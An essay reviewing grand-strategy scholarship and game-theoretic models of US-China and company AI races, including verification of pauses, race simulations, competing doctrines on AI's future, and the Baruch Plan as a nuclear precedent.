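# Can There Be One Grand Strategy for Transformative AI? States, Companies and the Lessons of Earlier Technologies

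## What a grand strategy is, and what would make one coherent

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive or what form they will take, but governments and companies already plan for them, and each one's plans affect what the others can do. A grand strategy is an actor's long-term way of using all its means (military, economic, diplomatic, technical) to achieve its main ends. Historians and political scientists have mostly applied the term to single states, especially the United States during the Cold War. Some writers on AI now want a grand strategy for everyone who builds or governs the technology, including rival states and competing companies. Whether the idea can apply to such a group depends partly on what it means and partly on what could keep parties who do not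 trust each other committed to a shared plan.

Only a few actors have much influence over how transformative AI arrives. The US and Chinese governments matter most, because nearly all the most capable models come from companies under their jurisdiction. These frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Chip makers supply their compute, the chips and processing power needed to train and run models. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of these chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the Taiwanese and Dutch governments also have jurisdiction over parts of the supply chain. Any government with a large market, or a bloc such as the European Union, can also set terms for developers who want to sell there.

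*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists what states and AI developers can each do. A state can regulate, nationalise a company, fund research, attack a rival's project or sign a treaty. A developer can decide which systems to build and release, accept outside audits, merge with a competitor, or commit to stopping its own work and helping someone else's. A plan needs both groups, because states have most of the power to compel action and developers have most of the knowledge about which actions are worth compelling.

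### Three meanings of the term

The modern use of "grand strategy" goes back to B. H. Liddell Hart (1895-1970), a British soldier, journalist and self-trained historian. *Article Review 93* (Roland, 2018) explains that he thought of it as a higher form of military strategy, one that considered the state's overall goals and all the means available to it, of which armed force was only one. Later scholars kept the link between ends and means but disagreed about the rest. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen defined grand strategy as "a state's theory about how it can best 'cause' security for itself", a definition that *Does Grand Strategy Matter?* (Kirss) treats as a touchstone for the field. *The Mythology of Grand Strategy* (Milevski, 2012) describes narrower and wider definitions, ranging from one that covers only a nation's goals and its use of military power to the view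 that grand strategy is broader than foreign policy as a whole.

Nina Silove, who studies international security, found in *Beyond the Buzzword* (2017) that scholars broadly agree that a grand strategy is long-term, concerns the state's highest priorities and covers all the spheres of statecraft. They disagree about what kind of thing it is. Some mean a deliberate, detailed plan, usually written down. Others mean an organising principle that leaders consciously use to guide their decisions. Still others mean a consistent pattern in the state's behaviour over many years, whether or not anyone intended it.

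Containment, the American policy of keeping Soviet power from spreading, fits all three meanings, which is one reason people argue about it so much. The general idea was a principle. The "Long Telegram" that the diplomat George Kennan sent from Moscow in 1946 counts as a plan in Silove's scheme, and so does NSC 68, a 1950 paper by President Harry Truman's National Security Council. Roland reads NSC 68 as a plan that put the principle of containment into operation. Someone who looked only at American conduct over the following four decades could call that conduct the grand strategy.

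It can be hard to infer a strategy from behaviour because different causes can produce the same conduct, a problem Silove discusses as equifinality. If two AI companies both delay a new model, the reason might be a shared principle or a shortage of chips.

Silove also expects a grand strategy to be coherent, meaning that its policies agree with one another, and balanced, meaning that its ends match its means. But she doubts that either quality belongs in the definition, since an incoherent grand strategy may simply be a bad one. Coherence is then a matter of degree. Among several actors, it is the degree to which their aims, actions and promises support one another.

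### Whether even one state can have one

Many scholars doubt that even a single government can carry out a coherent grand strategy. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), Richard Betts answered ten critiques of the practicability of strategy but still concluded that the prospects of carrying out a particular strategy successfully were weak at best. He was writing about strategy in war, "using military means to achieve political ends". In a later article, which Bennett (2025) summarises in *New writings on grand strategy*, Betts turned to grand strategy and attributed the difficulty to democracy. He argued that elected leaders put domestic issues first, leave office before long plans mature, and have their decisions blocked by the separation of powers, while day-to-day crises take up most of their remaining time.

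Drezner, Krebs and Schweller (2020), in *The End of Grand Strategy*, went further and advised the United States to do without a grand strategy. They argued that one works best where policymakers understand who holds power, the public broadly agrees on national goals, and institutions are stable. They thought that by 2020 the United States met none of these conditions. Power had spread to many more actors, including large corporations, and had become more useful for blocking and disrupting than for building. Americans had divided along party lines over foreign policy, and each new president could undo the last one's work because presidents have a near monopoly on defining the national interest abroad. Containment had endured because every president from Truman to Reagan largely shared the view of the world behind it. They recommended leaving decisions to regional commanders, envoys and subject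 experts, who would take small steps and learn by trial and error.

The obvious reply is that the people to whom Washington delegates decisions still need a basis for making them. Gavin and Steinberg (2020), in *Foreign Policy Needs a Road Map*, used the example of NATO enlargement. The United States may be safer when small countries can choose their allies free from coercion, or when it stays on good terms with the other great powers, even if that means leaving each of them a sphere of influence. Both views are plausible, but they cannot both guide policy, and a military commander in Europe has neither the information nor the authority to choose between them. In a rejoinder printed with Gavin and Steinberg's letter, Drezner and colleagues answered that the history did not support the theory. They argued that American policy in the early Cold War came together piecemeal and looks like a coherent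 strategy only in retrospect, and that firm strategic commitments had helped lead the European powers into war in 1914 and the United States into Iraq after 2001.

The sceptics seem to be right about the history, and one of their opponents has come close to conceding it. Gavin (2020), in *Blame It on the Blob?*, observed that experts treat containment as the gold standard, although the strategy that Kennan and others had crafted was in shambles by the end of 1950. The point about delegation still holds, however, because piecemeal policy also needs a ranking of aims, and without a shared one, different officials will rank them differently.

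The historian Hal Brands defends grand strategy on other grounds, arguing that leaders cannot avoid it. In a passage that Bennett quotes, he says that all leaders judge which goals and threats matter most and how to spend resources on them, whether by reasoning or by intuition. Classics of Strategy, a website of essays on strategic thought, sums up Brands's book on the subject as finding that doing this well is extremely difficult yet essential to attempt. His argument that leaders cannot avoid grand strategy answers the claim that it does not exist, but only by defining it so broadly that having one is no achievement.

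Popescu (2017), in *Emergent Strategy and Grand Strategy*, takes a position between the two camps. The book borrows from business studies the idea of an emergent strategy, which takes shape as decision-makers respond to events and learn from them. Comparing American presidents during and after the Cold War, Popescu concludes that they generally did better when they worked this way than when they followed a design. Truman, under whom containment began, counts as a mainly emergent case.

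Kirss broadly accepts the argument but finds three faults in it. First, the contrast between emergent and grand strategy risks setting up a straw man, because no serious advocate of grand strategy forbids adjustment. Second, the judgments of success and failure are uncertain. It is hard to say even now whether the invasion of Afghanistan succeeded, and domestic politics or military technology might explain an outcome as well as the style of planning does. Third, Popescu relies heavily on official strategy papers, which often have little influence on what the government then does. These are fair criticisms of the evidence that emergent strategies do *better*. They are weaker objections to the more modest claim that a policy can become coherent through repeated correction without anyone having designed it at the start. That claim matters a good deal for AI because no one is in a position to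 design the whole policy.

### The call for a grand strategy for AI

In *Revisiting Grand Strategy*, a reply to Drezner and colleagues, the military historian Kuehn (2020) raised the idea of having more grand strategies, such as one for medicine and one for the climate. Grand strategies used to belong to states, but each of these would be organized around a problem. Coleman Snell and a co-author have since proposed one for AI in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In their opening post, *The Missing Piece*, they complain of wasted effort. They say that technical researchers devise safety measures that nobody has a way to adopt, policy specialists write frameworks without technical grounding, and the various camps cannot agree even on whether AI development should speed up or slow down. They compare the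 result to a network of computers with no operating system, in which each machine runs its own program and nothing allocates the work.

They reject the idea that coordination might arise without an explicit plan. Tacit coordination, they argue, works where objectives are simple and feedback is clear. AI offers neither, and some of the possible mistakes may be irreversible. They differ from the incrementalists on this last point, because trial and error is a good method only when the errors are survivable. If one error could be final, the case for deciding some things in advance becomes much stronger. But the example of 1914 supports the opposite conclusion, since the advance commitments made then proved hard to reverse. The disagreement is therefore about which mistake is more likely with AI, a failure to plan or a plan that locks its parties into the wrong course, and the series does not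 settle it.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule that assigns a player an action in every situation the player might face. The series defines a grand strategy as a set of such rules, one for each member of a coalition, that together bring about a result the members could not reach if each looked after only itself. The fuller version of the definition also requires that the members largely share the goal and that each rule be a "best response", meaning that it serves the player best given what the others are doing.

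A small example shows how demanding this requirement is. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the racer gets 3. Each developer does best by matching its rival, since 4 beats 3 when the rival holds back and 2 beats 0 when the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, and to reach mutual restraint, the better outcome, each developer needs assurance that the other will hold back.

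If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2, instead of the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is no longer a set of best responses, so by the series' definition it could not be a grand strategy unless something changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

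*The Missing Piece* describes AI as a stag hunt with features of the tragedy of the commons, where each herder gains by grazing one more animal but together they ruin the pasture. That description fits both versions of the example, so it leaves open which one applies. The answer is important and depends on what the parties think they would gain by winning a race.

Alongside the definition the series sets out five principles, the first two of them from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war:

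- Friction: tasks that look simple on paper become difficult in execution, and a plan has to allow for this.
- Reciprocal effect (*Wechselwirkung*): every move changes the situation and prompts a countermove, as each side's steps did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.
- Unity of purpose: all the instruments of power work towards the same goals. Goals drift, so the series recommends independent oversight boards with the power to audit, incentives that reward progress towards the goal, and regular reviews.
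- Resource management: planners balance present needs against later ones and keep a reserve.
- Adaptability: the goal stays fixed while the methods change. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several technical routes at once so that it could shift resources when one of them stalled.

The principles are hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires a rule for every party in every possible situation. That would be the most complete plan possible, far beyond NSC 68. In the formal theory, a strategy already contains the response to each surprise, but in practice nobody can list the surprises, which is why the principles include friction and adaptability. The definition is more useful as a standard of comparison than as a description of anything that governments and companies could write down and sign.

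### A coalition has no commander, budget or electorate

The literature mostly reserves the term "grand strategy" for states, but Snell and the co-author deliberately extend it to companies, non-profits and coalitions of states, companies and non-profits. Existing scholarship leaves some room for this. Roland points out that Silove never asks whether non-state actors can have grand strategies, and Kirss sees no need to confine them to states. Kirss does warn against definitions so loose that an athlete's career plan would qualify. Extending the concept makes sense only if the features that made it useful still apply, and three of them do not apply here.

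When two departments of a state want opposite things, a president or cabinet can choose between them, and the losing department is expected to comply. The argument over NATO enlargement was essentially about the need for someone with authority to rank the aims. No office has authority over all of the US government, the Chinese government and the companies, so when they disagree, they strike a bargain, one side gives way, or the disagreement continues.

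A coalition also has no common budget. The series' best illustration of resource management is the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to western Europe after the Second World War. European governments had to pay matching sums in their own currencies into special accounts, and generally needed American approval to spend them. This kept their spending in line with the plan because one country was giving the money. In AI, each developer raises its own capital and each government votes its own funds, so no one can cut off all the funding of a party that departs from the strategy.

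Perhaps the least obvious gap is that an AI coalition has no shared electorate. Drezner and colleagues thought that a grand strategy needs a public with some common story about the world, and that even the United States no longer had one. Members of an AI coalition answer separately to American voters, the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, shareholders and boards, so someone who makes a concession that helps the coalition may lose their job.

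The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane* (2016) rejects as unachievable any definition of grand strategy that requires coordinating an entire nation's resources. It accepts a narrower definition, an idea that ties together the planning of a whole government but not a whole society. By that standard, a plan that bound private AI companies would be too ambitious within one country, and even more so across two rival ones.

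Defenders of the extension can point to coalitions that have worked. The series cites the Western alliance in the Cold War, the eradication of smallpox under the World Health Organization, and Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and competing firms maintain together. These examples show that a common commander is not always necessary. But the Western allies had a dominant member that carried much of the cost, and their adversary was outside the alliance. Governments joined the smallpox campaign because each wanted the disease gone, and no country lost anything when its neighbour succeeded. A firm that improves Linux gets to use the improvement itself. In a plan for AI that included both Washington and Beijing, the adversaries would both be members, and each could get at least some of what it wanted only at the other's expense.

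### One agreed plan, or separate plans that fit

"A grand strategy for AI" can mean either one plan that the parties have agreed, with duties for each of them, or separate strategies that each party makes for its own reasons and that happen to fit together. The series describes an example of the second kind, though it does not count it as a grand strategy. Companies and governments that operate satellites, some of them bitter rivals, coordinate to avoid collisions in orbit. They rely on bilateral agreements, technical standards and a strong shared interest in not losing their own satellites, without a common vision or master plan.

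With an agreed plan, each party knows what the others have promised, which makes a breach easier to recognise, but the parties have to negotiate the plan and renegotiate it when the technology changes. Separate plans that merely fit together need no agreement and can start at once. However, they last only while each party has its own reasons to follow them, and because no one has promised anything, no one is obliged to give warning before changing course. A strategy can be coherent in either form, so the parties may not need to agree fully on a single road map.

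Either way, four questions separate a coherent arrangement from an incoherent one.

*Are the parties' aims compatible?* Aims can differ and still be compatible. Two governments can both avoid losing control of an AI system, but only one of them can gain a decisive lead. Most actors hold aims of both kinds, so how they rank their aims matters more than which aims they hold. A company may sincerely want both safety and market share, and show which it puts first only when it has to give up some of one for the other.

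*Do their actions cancel out?* Parties with the same aim can still thwart each other. A government works against itself if it asks developers to be cautious but awards its contracts to whoever has the most capable model. Because of Clausewitz's reciprocal effect, an action also has to be judged together with the response it provokes. A measure that slows a rival for a year but persuades it to build an independent industry may leave whoever adopted the measure worse off.

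*Can others check the promises?* Inside a government, a superior can demand to see a subordinate's work. Rivals need verification, meaning arrangements for checking that the other parties keep an agreement. In the stag hunt above, holding back makes sense only for a player who believes the other is holding back too, and a player who cannot check will often race for fear of being left with nothing. Verification matters even more in the other version of the game, where a party gains by cheating even when everyone else is honest, and only the likelihood of being caught restrains it. Some promises are easier to check than others. An inspector can count buildings full of chips more easily than detect ideas for training a better model.

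*Does the arrangement survive a change of leaders or interests?* Containment lasted through eight presidents of two parties, from Truman to Reagan. Betts and Drezner and colleagues give reasons to think that few policies will now last as long. Companies are no steadier than governments. A board can replace a chief executive in a weekend, and a firm that falls behind has a new reason to leave a pact it joined while it was ahead. Popescu's work on presidents suggests that some change is healthy, and an arrangement that could never adjust would break sooner. But the reason for staying in has to last, and it is most likely to do so when it does not depend on one person's convictions or one company's market position.

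## Why states and developers race, and why they disagree about the stakes

A government or company that wants everyone to slow down may still speed up, because slowing down alone could leave it at a rival's mercy. Game theorists study such problems with payoff tables, which put a number on how much each side values each possible outcome. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives payoffs for two countries that each either pause their most advanced AI development or continue it. The table below shows one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

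| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In the table, each country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally unless only one of them races. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both values is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If neither races, each gets 90% of 3 (1 for survival and 2 for shared control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A lone racer gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the table is only an illustration.

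As in the previous section's example, where the lone racer got 5, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### What detection changes

Suppose the two countries agree to pause and one secretly cheats. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 from an open race instead of 3.2. At a 32% chance of detection, the cheat can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying. If the chance is any higher, complying is better. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers cheating does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

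Inspections can therefore miss a lot and still remove the incentive to cheat. But a government that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or recklessness, would succeed about two times in three. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome, since a country that expects its rival to cheat has no reason to comply.

The protection weakens as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After two years of pausing, catching up takes only 5.7 months. Inspectors then have less time to find a cheat and need more thorough, costlier inspections. After about 19 months, these cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspection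 extends this limit to almost 32 months. Both limits depend on invented payoffs, but the catch-up time shrinks as long as compute keeps growing, whatever the payoffs. Catching up is also faster between close rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader could do it in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and in this example no agreement would hold.

An agreement can discourage cheating by limiting the defector's advantage, as well as by making cheating easier to detect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reviews earlier work showing that repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation if the parties are patient and can detect and punish cheating. That result applies better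 to trade disputes than to a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), because the winner of such a race might leave the loser no later chance to retaliate.

### Whether winning is worth it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes the assumption behind all this, that a country does best by racing while its rivals hold back. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished, losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower democratic institutions at home. The race would then be a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it expected the other to.

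Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. Their argument requires that a lone racer get 2 and a country that holds back alone get 0, but their printed table swaps these two figures. With the payoffs the argument requires, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is holding back too. In the previous section's stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the chance had to be above two in three. Countries therefore need less trust in each other to hold back when a race looks much worse than mutual restraint.

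*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure while its rival advances. Both conclusions depend on the payoffs assumed, and the mathematics cannot establish which payoffs are right. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the danger is not enough to stop a race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The United States builds the system because it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control.

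### More teams, more enmity and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which any number of teams can race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

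A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are almost equally able and the least careful one tends to win.

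In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The next table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2.

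| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. More teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims.

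They also find, less intuitively, that public information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses its level of safety based on its lead over the second team, and takes few precautions if that lead is narrow. A team that cannot see how close the race is has less reason to take that risk. This seems to count against verification, since inspections provide information.

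The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because the teams choose their safety once and cannot respond to one another afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and danger arises when the more capable firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, self-interest leads them to pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can last. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Inspectors will often learn both whether a rival has kept its word, which supports restraint, and how close it is, which can encourage recklessness.

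### Bargaining abroad and at home

These models treat each country or company as a single player. In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government bargains both with foreign governments and with its own legislators, industries and voters. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. A small win-set can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions, but it also makes failure more likely. Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a leader signs in good faith but cannot carry out the agreement because of opposition at home.

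Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington and Beijing are negotiating a cap on the size of AI training runs, set as a multiple of the largest run so far. Chinese companies have fewer chips, so Beijing will not accept a cap above 4. The White House would accept any cap, but American developers have borrowed heavily to build data centres and can persuade Congress to block anything below 5. Both governments would accept a cap of 3 or 4, but Congress would block either one.

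Washington might then exempt the computing that serves existing customers and offer the developers government contracts. If that lowers their minimum to 3, a cap between 3 and 4 becomes possible, and American negotiators can honestly tell Beijing that 3 is the lowest figure they can deliver. Two years later, a new president who campaigned against the deal might withdraw from it. Beijing knows this before it signs, so it will want either a shorter agreement or something in return for the risk.

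### What happened when people played the race

Formal models leave out bluff, persuasion and mistakes. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game begun in 2018 about the race to advanced AI, includes all three. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the lessons of 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

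In the basic design, four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions that it devises itself and divides its research effort among technologies on a branching chart. The last of these would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. A US election comes every second turn, or every four years in the game.

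Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at effective altruism conferences and the other 38 with existing groups, including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university classes. At least 39 of the 43 included some players with expert knowledge of AI.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, though the facilitators give no exact count. The facilitators then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme chose to defect. Negotiations near the end, under time pressure, mostly failed. Cooperation usually began when a government nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it. Company teams stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the option of delaying deployment for safety, and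 no team took it. In quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

The games also support Putnam's point about the second table. Elections that moved the White House from a Democrat to a Republican usually damaged trust and agreements. A US team that tried to nationalise a company faced an extra test representing opposition in Congress or the courts. Agreements were rare, which is discouraging because good endings nearly always required coordination.

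However, a game cannot show how often any of this would really happen. The designers built a race into the rules and deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were educated Europeans and North Americans, and they tended to portray China as steadier and more careful than the United States, which may reflect Western ideas about China more than how China would actually behave. The players also did not risk losing a real war, company or election.

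*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experiment with a much simpler race. In each round, companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is 50% faster but adds to the winner's risk of a setback. Language models played more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a doubtful substitute for human players in such exercises.

### Three views of where AI is heading

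Real decision-makers disagree about the prize and the danger, unlike the players in most of these models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert opinion into three groups.

The *dominance doctrine* holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power. The argument has three steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, and because better systems do the research faster, even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Second, the leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including some that make a rival's nuclear arsenal useless. Third, it can disarm its opponents with little effort, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes for good. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its AI. People who believe the doctrine may accept considerable danger to avoid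 coming second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Proponents of the *extinction doctrine* largely share these expectations about speed and power, but they think humanity is likely to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it, and either die out or lose its power permanently. Racing makes this more likely because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, it leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

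The *replacement doctrine* expects AI to take over some or most human work without overturning the economic and military order. Its adherents range from optimists about growth to people who fear unemployment, manipulation and concentrated wealth. They don't think AI progress will reach a point after which one side rules the others, so they see nothing to win in the kind of race the dominance doctrine describes.

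Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the doctrines are not sharply separated and that many experts hedge between them. They worked from public statements, which do not show how many officials hold each view or what officials believe in private.

### The same interests, different strategies

Proposals for governing transformative AI fall broadly into three strategies. *Cooperative development* would use national and international rules to keep careful developers in the lead, so that many well-controlled systems can guard against dangerous ones. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States and its allies would speed up, perhaps by nationalising companies, to build transformative AI first and protect themselves from everyone else. A *global moratorium* would halt development above some level of capability until researchers knew how to make the next systems safe.

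The choice among cooperation, strategic advantage and a moratorium depends heavily on how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard it is to align AI systems, that is, to get them to pursue the goals people intend. If transformative AI is twenty or more years away, cooperation has time to work even if alignment is hard. If it is less than five years away and alignment is fairly easy, the greater worry is that someone else will misuse the technology first, which favours strategic advantage. If time is short and alignment is very hard, only a moratorium helps, because nobody could control the result, no matter who won the race. A moratorium may also be best if only a year or two remains, even with easy alignment, because societies would have no time to prepare. The hardest cases are in the middle, such as when ten years remain and alignment is moderately difficult. AI systems might then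 appear safe in tests without being so, and ordinary regulation could miss the problem.

For someone unsure about both questions, it also matters how easily governments can switch from one strategy to another. Governments that cooperate can tighten their rules into a moratorium, but a government that has spent years racing will struggle to regain its rivals' trust. A moratorium is hard to end safely, because chips accumulate while it lasts and progress could be very fast afterwards. Cooperation is therefore the better starting point under uncertainty, unless there is too little time for it to take effect.

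Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to show how a government's beliefs change its best choice. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad a government thinks that catastrophe would be. Both rivals pause out of self-interest if it seems bad enough, and both race if it seems mild compared with losing the race. In between, they may each be willing to pause if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. They cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that losing control of AI is seen as increasingly harmful. Such letters and polls are weak evidence about governments, because the officials who would decide may not share the views of scientists or the public.

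Gan's formulas can show the same effect when only governments' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe differ. In the table below, every government values survival and control as before and faces the same costs. The second row is Gan's own example.

| Believed risk if neither, one or both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Race |
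| 10%, 20%, 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Do as the rival does |
| 10%, 60%, 80% | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Hold back |

A government in the last row would pause even if its rival did not, while one in the third row would pause if assured that its rival was pausing too. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government in the second row from cheating, but one that sees no risk would cheat unless the chance were at least 70%. An agreement between governments with different beliefs therefore has to be strict enough to deter the one that fears catastrophe least. That government also has the least reason to pay for inspections, because it values mutual restraint only 0.6 more than a race, compared with 1.5 in Gan's example.

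## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the order that followed its failure

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority that would run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them. Governments later built a looser collection of treaties, inspections and export rules, which different groups of countries adopted at different times and for their own reasons. People who want a common plan for AI draw on both the failed proposal and the piecemeal order that followed, which partly worked.

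### An authority to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what controls the United States should seek at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The committee passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives from the chemical, electrical and telephone industries. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

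The consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and agreed unanimously that it would fail. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so a country could legally get most of the way to a weapon. Its neighbours would suspect it of this and have a reason to start secret programmes of their own. Inspecting just one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want the job, and inspectors who did no research themselves could not recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

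The alternative depended on the fact that uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural substance that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so anyone who wanted a bomb had to begin with it. The consultants remarked that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron would do. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do most kinds of research and run their own power stations, with fuel from the Authority. Inspection would then be much simpler. An inspector who found a government running an enrichment plant would not need to work out what it was for, because only the Authority could lawfully run one.

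The Authority would also keep its plants balanced across several countries, so that no country would begin the next arms race far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan relied on an unproven technique called "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Critics doubted this as soon as the report came out, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped. The plan also called for the United States to give up its secrets and plants in stages, with the bomb itself last, but nobody said when it would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that just explaining the plan to other governments could take a year off a rival's five-year bomb programme.

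### Baruch's penalties, Gromyko's ban and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and wrote his own version. His speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto the Council's decisions, but Baruch wanted no veto over punishment for atomic violations. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, and he thought that left too little time for debate.

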